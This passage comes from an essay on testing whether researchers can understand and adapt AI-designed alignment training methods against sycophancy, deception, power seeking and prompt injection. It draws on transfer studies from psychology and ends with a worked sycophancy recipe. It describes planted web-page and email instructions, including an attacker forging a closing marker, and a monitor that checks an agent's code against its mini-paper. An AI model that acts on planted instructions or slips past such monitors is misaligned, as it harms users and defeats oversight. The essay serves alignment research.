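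Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human result.

The agents scored better than the human researchers, but Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. Nobody in the study did that refining, though, which is close to what people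 have to do in the modification test.

Organisers could also take a method from an older study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. They have published their code. More effort went into its human baseline than into the newer study's, since Anthropic reports that two researchers spent seven days iterating on four promising methods. But the older study covers one research problem, while the newer one gives organisers ten failures to choose from.

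### What a mini-paper contains

The agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore required each agent to describe its method in a "mini-paper" before training. They wanted a person to be able to understand the method and perhaps verify it or develop it further. Each mini-paper must contain:

- a descriptive title;
- a neutral abstract that claims no results;
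- a motivation, which argues from first principles why the failure arises and why the method should reduce it;
- related work, with at least five references;
- the training objective, with its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) as an equation, and the mechanism by which it changes the model's behaviour;
- the sources of the data and how the agent builds each part of it;
- the training settings;
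- declarations about any other AI models used, and that the method uses no benchmark data.

The system locks the mini-paper before anyone sees a score, and later posts it unchanged alongside the result. Without the lock, an agent whose method worked for an unexpected reason could rewrite the motivation to fit. A monitor also compares the mini-paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different, or if the mini-paper leaves out a detail needed to reproduce the run. If the agent edits the code after approval, the monitor must approve it again.

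These are good rules, and most human papers would break them. But they do much more to keep the description of the method accurate than the explanation of why it works. A monitor can confirm that a program mixes six kinds of training example, as one of the winning methods does, but not that the mixture works for the reason given in the motivation. The agent wrote the motivation as a prediction and could not correct it afterwards. A high score supports that prediction a little, but it would also support any rival explanation that predicted a high score. Organisers should tell participants this, or some will mistake the motivation for a finding.

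A text can also give enough detail to reproduce a method but not enough to adapt it. Chen and colleagues print two mini-papers on deception in the same small model, Gemma-2-2B, one by a human researcher and one by an agent. Both specify "eager attention", a slower way of computing one part of the model. The human researcher explains that the faster ways skip a step this family of models needs, which corrupts the training. The agent's mini-paper just lists the setting. Someone adapting the method to another family of models from that text alone could not tell whether the method itself needs the setting or only Gemma does.

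Chen and colleagues do not report testing whether the mini-papers achieve their purpose. The 28 researchers wrote up their own ideas, and nobody had to explain, repair or extend an agent's method after reading about it. So we don't yet know whether people can understand these methods from the mini-papers. A modification test would be a natural way to find out.

### Two problems with the available methods

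Most of the agents' methods recombine known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, which here means training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a worse one. Many alignment researchers have used both techniques. A participant who has spent two years on preference optimisation could adapt such a method without learning much from the agent's version, so her success would be hard to interpret.

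In the deception example, the best human idea and the best agent method both centre on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. A specialist could plausibly have arrived at most of the agent's method without seeing it. The agent added pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. These are meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. If organisers use this method, they should look for a target case in which the pairs matter.

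They could also look for a more original method. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. This raised the winner's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy (human ideas scored 36) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking (human ideas scored 41). In the Petri conversations, the novel power-seeking method did far better than the ordinary winner, while the novel sycophancy method did worse than the ordinary winner and only slightly better than the original model. The power-seeking method therefore looks like the better candidate, but I would not put much weight on an AI judge's judgment of what would surprise a specialist.

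Organisers can check this by describing the alignment failure and the benchmarks to a few specialists and asking what method they would try. If several suggest the source method, it is a poor choice.

The methods also grew more complicated during a run. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every mini-paper from 1 (one standard training step) to 100 (six or more interacting parts), and the ratings rose over time for all ten failures. A participant may fail on a complicated method because there is too much to keep in mind, or succeed by removing parts that had no effect.

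Organisers may often be able to use a simpler method with little loss in performance. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. On average, a run reached about four-fifths of its final score in its first quarter. In the Petri conversations, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 8.7 for prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the middle method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two failures, with four methods each.

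Organisers should also retrain the source method with each part removed in turn. They will need repeated runs because the benchmarks have about 200 examples on average. At that size, a score near 50% on right-or-wrong answers has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a minor part.

All this advice is for people who are free to choose a method. A developer who already plans to use a particular method has to test that one, however complicated it is, because success with a simpler method would be little evidence that people understand the one the developer plans to use.

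### Whether documents can carry the understanding

Programmers have argued for decades about how much someone can learn from code and documents alone. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) held that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he called their theory of the program. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do certain things and can also explain, justify and answer questions about them.

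According to Naur, someone who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond its documentation: explain how each part relates to the activity in the world that it handles, say why each part is as it is, and respond constructively to requests for changes. The modification test directly measures the ability to make changes, and the eager-attention example concerns the ability to say why a part is there.

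Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Group B received the annotated code, many written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A.

Group B then proposed ways to add the new features, and group A reviewed them. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. They instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took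 over the compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the documents had failed to convey the most important design ideas. He argued that to fit a change into a program, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces. New programmers therefore have to work closely with people who already have the theory. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, but a few lines later he made the weaker claim that attempts to do so are costly and likely to produce a different theory.

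Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, agreed that programming is theory building but called this conclusion an "unproved assertion". He believed that better documentation could communicate "everything necessary for the maintenance and modification of programs". Miller quotes Knuth's reply in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* but sides with Naur. Miller argues that a theory includes know-how, which no text contains, since someone could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle.

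Miller is right about juggling, but this does not refute Knuth. Knuth needs only to claim that a competent reader can gain the ability by studying the text, perhaps with some practice, and people do learn skills from books. Naur's evidence is also thin for a claim of impossibility. He had two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, and nobody compared good documentation with bad in either. His other case, a system for monitoring factories, ran to about 200,000 lines of code, whereas an agent's training method is a single self-contained program that a good researcher could probably read in a day.

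Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work, including ways that ignore the program's theory. In the compiler case, Group B's patches might have passed every test of the finished compiler. A participant in the modification test could likewise add something to the source method that works in the target case but shows no grasp of the design, and a benchmark would not reveal this.

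The case also raises the question of who could take the role of group A. Naur thought that only people can hold the theory that keeps a program alive, so by his standard an AI-designed method would not be alive to begin with.

### Code, explanation and questions

Organisers have roughly three options for the study material. They can give participants only the code, the code and the mini-paper, or both along with the chance to question the AI system that designed the method.

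Participants given only the code have to work out the purpose of each part themselves. This makes their success more impressive and keeps them from being misled by a persuasive but false rationale. But this setup is somewhat artificial, since a developer would normally have the agent's write-up. Participants might also waste days on a detail that one sentence could have explained, and their failure would then reflect the missing explanation more than the method.

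Giving participants the code with the mini-paper seems the best default. Chen and colleagues intended people to work from these, and using them tests whether Knuth's optimism holds for methods of this size. Organisers should add the original scores so that participants can tell whether they have reproduced the method. They should hold back their own results from removing each part, because those results reveal which parts matter. Participants can run such experiments themselves on the original model, in line with Naur's view that the most important activity in teaching programmers is doing the relevant work under guidance.

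Letting participants question the AI author seems closest to group A's advice, but that author may no longer be available. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study began each cycle in a fresh session with only their notes. Organisers would have to start a new session of the same model and give it the notes, the code and the mini-paper. The new session would also be relying on those documents, and it might invent a reason for a setting that the original agent had copied from elsewhere. Live questions also give each participant different information, and the ban on AI help means they must end before anyone sees the target case.

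Organisers could get much of the benefit from a fixed question sheet, though this is only a suggestion and no published trial has tested it. A few researchers who will not take part would study the method and write down their questions. The organisers would put these questions to the AI system once, check the answers by experiment where they can, and mark the rest as unconfirmed. Every participant would then get the same sheet of questions and answers. An answer such as "the setting is needed only for Gemma" would be easy to check by training another model with and without the setting.

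### How long to study

No published experiment shows how long people need to study an AI-designed alignment method before they adapt it. The human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had already published in the field and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. By contrast, the programmers who diagnosed faults in the factory system Naur described had worked on it full time for several years.

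If participants have too little time, the test measures their reading speed. More time is fairer, but it costs more and makes the result less representative of what the developer could do in an emergency. A training run takes about half an hour and scoring perhaps the same, so a participant with one GPU could try about eight variations in a working day. Two or three days might be enough for a simple method, and two weeks for one with six interacting parts, but these are guesses that a pilot would have to correct.

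It may be better to set a standard as well as a time limit. Participants could study until they have reproduced the original result and answered a short factual quiz on what the code does, up to a maximum of, say, five days. Organisers would record how long each person took. If someone cannot reproduce the result in that time, that is useful evidence about the method's documentation, but they should not go on to the target case, because failing there would be uninformative.

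### Keeping the answer out of the material

The study material must not contain the adaptation that participants have to find. Five agents spent up to two days improving on one another's methods for the same failure and posted each result with its code. If participants can browse the other methods from the run, they may find a later one that already solves the target case. They should get only the chosen method, without the leaderboard, the other agents' posts or the shared survey, whose entries describe when each technique would or would not help.

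Some possible target cases already have published answers. Chen and colleagues moved the power-seeking method from a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to one from another family with 14 billion, and it still worked. If an organiser chose that move as the target case, participants would be repeating a published result, and the task might not require any real adaptation.

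Even the reference list can reveal the answer. The human mini-paper on deception cites a 2025 paper by Irpan and colleagues that uses consistency training, the same core technique, against both sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. If that were the source method and sycophancy the target case, a participant could simply follow the cited paper. Code can also reveal the answer, through an unused option for another model or a comment about something the agent meant to try next.

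Once organisers have chosen a target case, they can check the material for such leaks. They might ask two specialists who know the target case to mark every passage in the material that points to a solution. If a marked passage has nothing to do with how the source method works, the organisers can delete it. If participants need the passage to understand the method, the organisers should keep it and change the target case.

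## Choosing how far the new case should be from the original

After choosing a source method, organisers still have to decide how different the target case should be from the original. If the two are nearly the same, participants may only have to change a few settings. If they are very different, the source method may be no help, and the test would measure how well people invent their own methods. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem for more than a century. They use the word "transfer" when people apply what they learned in one situation to another. Transfer is near when the situations are much alike, as when someone who can drive a car rents a van, and far when they are very different, as when someone uses what she knows about traffic jams to speed up a computer network.

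None of the main experiments on transfer involved researchers adapting a technical method, and some had very few participants. But the experiments give organisers some idea of what to expect as the new case becomes less like the original.

### How far practice carries over

Around 1900, many teachers believed that studying Latin or mathematics trained pupils to reason better about everything. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested a small part of this belief. Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, and estimated the first shapes again without checking.

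One of them, E.B., finished the practice with an average error of 0.4 square centimetres. E.B.'s average error was 4.1 on similar rectangles without checking. It was 7.9 on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of about the same size, down from 10.5 before any practice. Two of the six people got worse at these other shapes.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", which can be ideas as well as habits. Another participant, Be., cut the average error on the other shapes from 28.0 to 5.2, apparently by learning to correct for a constant bias in the guesses, a correction that works as well for triangles as for rectangles. The experiment had only six participants and no unpractised group for comparison, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that people can become excellent at one task and hardly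 improve at very similar ones.

Organisers can roughly measure distance by listing everything a researcher relies on in the original case, then crossing out whatever no longer holds in the target case. Which items they cross out matters more than how many. If the web-page recipe moves from English pages to Spanish ones, they cross out very little. If an attacker can forge the closing marker, they cross out only one item, but the rest of the recipe may depend on it.

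### Whether knowing the principle helps

Charles Judd thought that people apply what they have practised to new situations more easily when they know the principle behind it. In 1908 he described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group heard a full explanation of this, and the other only practised. At first both did about equally well. When the experimenters reduced the water to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others made large and persistent errors.

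Anyone who believes in the modification test would hope for this result, but Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941, Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder published a similar experiment with 90 boys, who fired an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. Thirty boys got no explanation. Thirty read a short explanation with a diagram of a rock in a lake. The other thirty read the same text plus a sentence saying that the deeper the lake, the further the rock is from where it seems to be. Each boy fired until he had made three good hits in a row, first through six inches of water and then through two.

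| What the boys read | Average shots to find the right aim, six inches | Average shots to find the right aim, two inches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Explanation with the sentence about depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that knowing the theory helps transfer. The best-informed boys needed 1.37 fewer shots than the uninformed ones at a depth of six inches and 1.40 fewer at two inches, so the explanation helped about as much with the original problem as with the changed one. All three groups, including the boys who had only practised, needed about 3.1 fewer shots at the second depth than at the first. Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

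A boy with an air gun doesn't need to know about refraction to hit an underwater target within ten shots, because he sees where each shot lands and can correct the next one. A participant in the modification test who can run the training as often as she likes could similarly succeed by trial and error, without understanding the method.

The sentence about depth improved the boys' scores slightly more than the rest of the explanation did, and it concerned the condition the experimenters were about to change. If the study material includes a remark about how the method behaves when the condition that will change in the new case is varied, the new case is closer to the original than it looks.

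Hendrickson and Schroeder calculated that the target would appear about 3.1 inches from its true position in the deeper water and about 1.0 inch in the shallower. A good hit had to land within 0.69 inches of the centre, so a boy who kept his old aim was almost certain to miss. Organisers should likewise choose a change large enough to make the unmodified source method clearly fail, and run that method in the target case to make sure it does.

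### Whether to tell participants that the source method is relevant

People may know a solution and still not think of using it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely, so he divides his army and sends a small group along each road.

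In one experiment, all the students who read a story were told that it might help them. Of those who read about the attack, 76% found the solution or part of it, compared with 8% of students who read no story. A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but for a parade. The general's problem in that story had less in common with the doctor's, and 49% of the group found the solution or part of it.

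In another experiment, 27 students memorised the attack story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a memory test, then tried the tumour puzzle. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without that instruction, 3 of 15 (20%) did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but 12 of the 15 said they had not thought of using any of the stories.

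These groups were small, but Pedone (2001) gives similar round figures for Gick and Holyoak's work as a whole: about 10% of people solve the puzzle without a story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people make such connections unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look unlike each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* entry reports that people tend to be reminded of cases with similar surface details, not similar underlying relations, but adds that researchers later disputed this generalisation.

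Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem sometimes used a relevant clue they came across later, although nobody had told them it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order, giving students the puzzle before the story, and found no advantage. Of these students, 35% solved the puzzle straight after the story, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

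Participants in the modification test get a much stronger hint than Gick and Holyoak gave theirs, because the organisers hand them a method and ask them to adapt it. The test cannot show whether they would have thought of the method themselves. This is usually acceptable. For example, when a developer's defence against planted instructions stops working, the team already knows which method to repair. It would be a bigger problem if a new kind of failure appeared and somebody had to remember a method designed for a different kind.

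Organisers can measure both abilities if they withhold the hint at first. In the experiment that varied the order of puzzle and story, the students tried the puzzle without a hint and then with one. Across the two orders, 43% solved it before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end. In an alignment version, participants might study three AI-designed methods and, two weeks later, receive a problem to which one of them applies. After a day's work, the organisers would tell them which one. This test would take longer, because participants would have to study three methods instead of one. It would also probably overstate how often researchers notice such connections in their own work, since anyone who has recently studied three methods will suspect that one of them is relevant.

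Whichever design they choose, organisers should tell participants only that the source method is relevant, and let them work out which part of it is. They should also expect the method to narrow participants' thinking. Students who had read the attack story proposed 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for students who had read nothing. In another experiment, students had to invent a plan for the general themselves, and their ideas sometimes misled them. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups one after another, and ten of these then proposed spreading the doctor's ray treatment out over time. That cannot work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Some of these students may have written the idea down without believing in it. Even so, studying the source method might make a participant do worse in a far case, and organisers can find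 out only if some comparable researchers attempt the case without it.

### How the write-up changes the distance

The distance between two cases depends partly on how people learned the first one. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, used two school topics that share the same mathematics. In algebra, students learn about sequences that grow by a constant amount. In physics, they learn about objects whose speed grows by a constant amount. In both cases:

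final value = starting value + increase per step × number of steps

In one algebra problem, a boy's weekly allowance is 50 cents from his sixth birthday and rises by 25 cents on each birthday after that. From his fifteenth birthday he gets 50 + 25 × 9 = 275 cents. In the matching physics problem, a train is travelling at 30 metres per second at the start of the third second and gains 5 metres per second every second. At the end of the ninth second its speed is 30 + 5 × 7 = 65 metres per second.

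Bassok and Holyoak first tried this in ordinary school classes. Students who had learned the algebra applied it to 72% of new algebra problems and to 72% of the physics problems, which they had never studied. Students who had learned the physics applied their method to all the physics problems and to none of the algebra ones. Later experiments with more closely controlled teaching found the same asymmetry. Algebra students usually saw the connection at once, even if every example in their lessons had been about money. They did worse when the physics problems came during a discussion of motion.

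Bassok and Holyoak attribute the asymmetry to how schools teach the two topics. Algebra lessons present the equations as a tool for any quantity that grows steadily. Physics lessons tie them to speed, time and distance and their units, so the students do not think of them when the question is about an allowance.

Participants could receive the same recipe in either form. One write-up might present it as a way to teach a model to ignore instructions in web pages, and another as a way to teach a model to ignore instructions from anyone except the user. The second description makes the email assistant a much nearer case, although the training code is identical. An AI agent's mini-paper usually describes one failure in one small model, so it resembles the physics lesson more than the algebra lesson. Organisers therefore have to settle on the study material before they can judge how far away a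 target case is.

The distance between two cases can also depend on which one is the original. A recipe designed for email, where attackers can forge the marker, would probably work on web pages with few changes. Moving from web pages to email is harder because the original recipe relied on a marker that attackers couldn't forge.

### Kinds of distance

Psychologists disagree about transfer partly because they mean different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, tried to sort this out with nine dimensions. Three concern what people transfer:

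- the kind of skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle;
- the change in performance that the experimenter measures, such as speed or accuracy;
- the demands on memory, which are lower if somebody tells people which earlier lesson to use.

The other six concern the situation: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time since learning, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speech. An experiment can be near on some of these and far on others. For example, Gick and Holyoak's students applied a solution from a military problem to a medical one, but within a single session.

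Barnett and Ceci argue that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. This limits what organisers could learn from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They could not learn how often alignment researchers can adapt a method to a new architecture by averaging over experiments with paper rectangles, school physics and puzzles about tumours.

Organisers can hold most of the nine dimensions constant, for example by having everyone work alone, in the same office, two days after studying the method. The choice of target case mainly changes the field of knowledge, and that dimension needs dividing further for alignment methods. The table below proposes a way to divide it for the web-page recipe, but no experiment has measured these distances.

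| What changes | A near change | A far change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages in another language | No harmless pages are available, so participants need another way to teach the model when to use outside text |
| Task | Summarising web pages instead of answering questions about them | Booking travel, where a planted instruction can do harm before the model gives its answer |
| Model size | A model four times larger from the same family | A model so large that participants can afford only one training run |
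| Architecture | A model from another family with the same kinds of layer | A model that reads screenshots, in which the user's words and outside text share one picture and markers cannot separate them |
| Objective | Ignoring planted advertisements as well as planted commands | Doubting false statements, such as changed bank details, while still using true ones |
| Threat model | An attacker who words the commands differently | An attacker who knows the recipe and forges the closing marker |

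Which changes count as near or far depends on the method. A new architecture may be a far change for a method that acts on one kind of layer, but it matters much less for one that works only through training data. Changing only the model's size will often leave the new case too close to the original. When Chen and colleagues moved their agents' leading methods to larger models, the improvement mostly held, so participants given that case might have had nothing to adapt.

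The table sorts changes by whether the reason for the method's success still holds, not by how new the case looks. A forged marker in an ordinary web page may make the recipe fail, even though the chat model and task are the same and the case looks almost identical to the original. People often do badly in such cases. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood reviewed experiments on memorising word lists and learning simple habits, and found that earlier learning gets in the way when people have to give a new response to a familiar cue, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. A case that looks new but needs only a longer training run may impress the organisers but require little of the participants.

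It is also easy to change too much at once. The email assistant used so far as the target case differs from the original in its data, task and threat model. A participant who fails on it may have misunderstood what the marker does, or may know little about email.

### Whether far transfer is too rare to ask for

Some psychologists would expect almost everyone to fail a far case. Detterman (1993) argues that transfer is not an important part of the explanation of intelligence, thinking or education, though he grants that the progress of civilisation looks like a long history of transfer, with inventors applying old principles to new situations. He adds that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer.

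Views on transfer differ widely. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* contrasts Detterman's view with Dyson's view that transfer is everywhere for those who know where to look, and notes that others doubt whether the concept is workable. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as transfer. When Gick and Holyoak's students had memorised the general's story, few solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, a result that sceptics can cite. Optimists can cite the separate group that was given a hint, nearly all of whom solved it.

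Unlike those students, participants in the modification test know the field, have studied the source method for days, and know that it is relevant. They may therefore succeed even if Detterman is right about ordinary learning. But organisers should learn from him that failure in a far case is normal and does not show that a participant is unusually bad at understanding.

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz made a different objection in their 1999 paper *Rethinking Transfer*. They argued that most transfer experiments measure "sequestered problem solving", in which people work without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. People who seem to have transferred nothing may still be better prepared to learn what the new situation requires, which Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning. In one of their examples, fifth-grade children and college students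 had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups made poor plans. But when they had to say what they would need to find out, the children asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the students asked how eagles depend on their habitat.

One good reason not to run the modification test as a closed-book exam is that a competent researcher who faces a new architecture will read about it and run small experiments before she changes anything. Organisers learn more if they let her do this. The unaided condition excludes AI systems, but it could still allow papers, documentation and a computer. Organisers could give everyone the same short introduction to the target architecture, then record what each participant looks up next and which experiment she runs first. Someone who immediately checks whether the model can tell a forged marker from a real one has learned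 something from the source method, even if she runs out of time.

The unaided condition excludes AI agents because an agent, unlike a manual, could supply the understanding that the test is meant to measure. If the developer instead wanted to know how well researchers normally perform, Bransford and Schwartz's argument would also count against this condition, since AI systems are now among a researcher's ordinary resources.

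### What the far case is supposed to separate

A far case should reveal the difference between routine and adaptive expertise, a distinction Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew in 1986. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change.

A researcher who has run the web-page recipe fifty times, with different ratios of planted to harmless pages, may be a routine expert in it. She knows which settings tend to work and can quickly get a good result on a new set of pages. When the new case is close to the original, she will do at least as well as a colleague who understands what the markers are for, and may well do better. Her experience stops helping only when an attacker can forge the marker, because changing the ratio of pages won't help the model distinguish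 a real marker from a forged one.

Before the test, organisers can check how far the target case is from the original by having a program try many combinations of the source method's existing settings in the target case, without changing the method's design. If one combination works, a routine expert can pass, and the organisers should treat the case as near, however unfamiliar it looks. If none works, participants probably have to change the design. The check takes computing time but no researcher's time, and with half-hour training runs, even a few dozen combinations are practical.

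The new case can also be too far from the original. An able researcher may then give up on the source method and solve the problem with something she already knew. She may be an adaptive expert in alignment research generally, but her success is weak evidence that she understands this method. The case is too far if specialists who have never seen the source method do as well on it as people who have studied it.

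### A rule for choosing several cases

A single target case tells organisers only that a participant got that far or did not. They would do better to choose three, each further than the last, before anyone starts the test. No published study has tried this for alignment methods, but the experiments above suggest a rule:

1. Write down what the source method seems to depend on, and pick the assumption that matters most.
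2. Choose a first case in which that assumption still holds but the settings need changing.
3. Choose a second case in which the assumption fails and everything else stays as it was.
4. Choose a third case in which the same assumption fails and the task or the architecture is new as well.

For the web-page recipe, the first case might be a model from another family that needs a different ratio of pages. The second would keep the original model and the original kind of web page, but let the attacker forge the closing marker. The third would be the email assistant, again with a forged marker. The unmodified method has to fail in all three. Changing only the settings should work in the first case and fail in the other two. The organisers also need reason to believe that the second and third cases are solvable, such as their own working solution.

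The series helps show where a person's difficulty lies. Someone who fails the first case probably has trouble with the code or needed more study time. Someone who passes the first and fails the second looks like a routine expert. Someone who fails only the third has already coped with the broken assumption once, so the organisers should look for the trouble in the new task. They should report the result for each case, because an average would hide these differences.

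Participants also improve with practice. All three of Hendrickson and Schroeder's groups did better on average at the second depth, even the one that had read nothing about refraction, and researchers who have just repaired the marker for web pages will probably find email easier. If there are enough participants, half can go straight to the third case to show how much the earlier cases helped. Splitting a group of only four or five is not worth doing, so everyone should take the cases in the same order, and the organisers should report that participants had already practised on the second case when they attempted the third.

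Three cases, at two or three days each, take up to nine working days of a specialist's time, so few organisers will want more. But a pilot may show that the cases are poorly spaced. If everyone passes the second case and fails the third, the organisers could drop the first and add one between the other two, such as the email assistant with its ability to send messages turned off.

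## A worked example: adapting a method against sycophancy

An agent in Chen and colleagues' study wrote a training recipe against sycophancy that is short enough to follow in full. This section uses it to show what a participant would have to understand and how an adaptation can go wrong. The recipe is real, but the three target cases and the attempts to solve them are invented.

### A survey entry, not a submitted method

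Chen and colleagues print two documents that agents wrote about sycophancy. One is a mini-paper titled "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO". In this method, the model answers a question and receives a templated challenge ("Are you sure? I think it is …"). It then writes one reply that keeps its answer and one that gives in. The agent uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common kind of preference optimisation in the study, to train the model to favour the first reply. The printed description includes no step to check whether the original answer was right, so the method might also teach the model to defend its mistakes.

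The other document is an entry that an agent added to the shared literature survey partway through the run. It summarises earlier papers and turns them into a self-distillation recipe for a small model. The recipe is not a submitted method. It has no mini-paper, and Chen and colleagues report no score for it. It makes a good worked example because it depends on a few clear assumptions, but organisers of a real test would first have to write the code and show that it reduces sycophancy.

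They might also reject it as too familiar. The papers it cites are about teaching a model new things efficiently or without damaging its existing knowledge. The agent added pairs of prompts with and without pressure, but Irpan and colleagues had done something close to that in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

Indirect evidence suggests that the recipe would work. In one extra run, Chen and colleagues let agents use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with almost any data they could construct. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap on the sycophancy benchmarks. In another run, agents could also compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, as the recipe does, and the best method closed 18.7%. Without these restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%, and it used a frozen copy whose internal signals the agent had pushed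 away from sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single run and covers only the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

### The recipe step by step

Suppose the question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" The model knows that the answer is Mercury, but often says Venus if the user does. The recipe works like this:

1. Make a copy of the model and freeze it. The frozen copy is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student.
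2. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt only asks the question. The pressured prompt adds "I'm sure it's Venus."
3. Give the student the pressured prompt and let it answer.
4. Go through that answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each point, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. Both see the same answer so far, but the teacher sees the clean prompt.
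5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The student and teacher start as the same model, so the teacher is better only because its prompt is better. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach new skills. There, the teacher's prompt includes a demonstration that the student's prompt lacks. In the sycophancy recipe, the student's prompt contains the extra text instead, and that text is harmful.

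*Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that participants should generate fresh answers during training, even though generating them all beforehand could save time. In its experiments, models forgot a lot of what they knew when they trained only on answers generated at the start, and much less when they trained on fresh answers. Refreshing the answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough.

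The recipe also includes anchor pairs, in which the student and the teacher get the same clean prompt. At first their probabilities are identical, so there is nothing to correct. If training against sycophancy changes how the student answers ordinary questions, the anchors pull its answers back toward the teacher's. The agent's entry recommends using more anchors when the model's other abilities begin to decline. But anchors about planets may do little to protect arithmetic, so the anchors have to cover the abilities the developer wants to keep.

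### The loss for one word

The comparison in step 4 uses a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, one of the entry's sources, also uses. At one position in the answer it is:

D = Σ S(v | p, h) × ln [ S(v | p, h) / T(v | c, h) ]

- p is the pressured prompt and c is the clean prompt.
- h is the part of the answer that the student has already written.
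- v is a possible next token, and Σ means adding up the terms for every possible v.
- S(v | p, h) is the probability the student gives to v after seeing p and h.
- T(v | c, h) is the probability the teacher gives to v after seeing c and h.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The loss is the average of D over all positions in all the sampled answers. With made-up probabilities for the first word, and all other words grouped together, the calculation looks like this:

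| Next word | Student, pressured prompt | Teacher, clean prompt | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.90) = −0.33 |
| Venus | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) = 1.49 |
| Any other word | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.07 |

D is therefore about 1.23. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.80 for Mercury, 0.12 for Venus and 0.08 for the rest, D falls to about 0.05. D reaches zero when the student's probabilities under pressure equal the teacher's without pressure.

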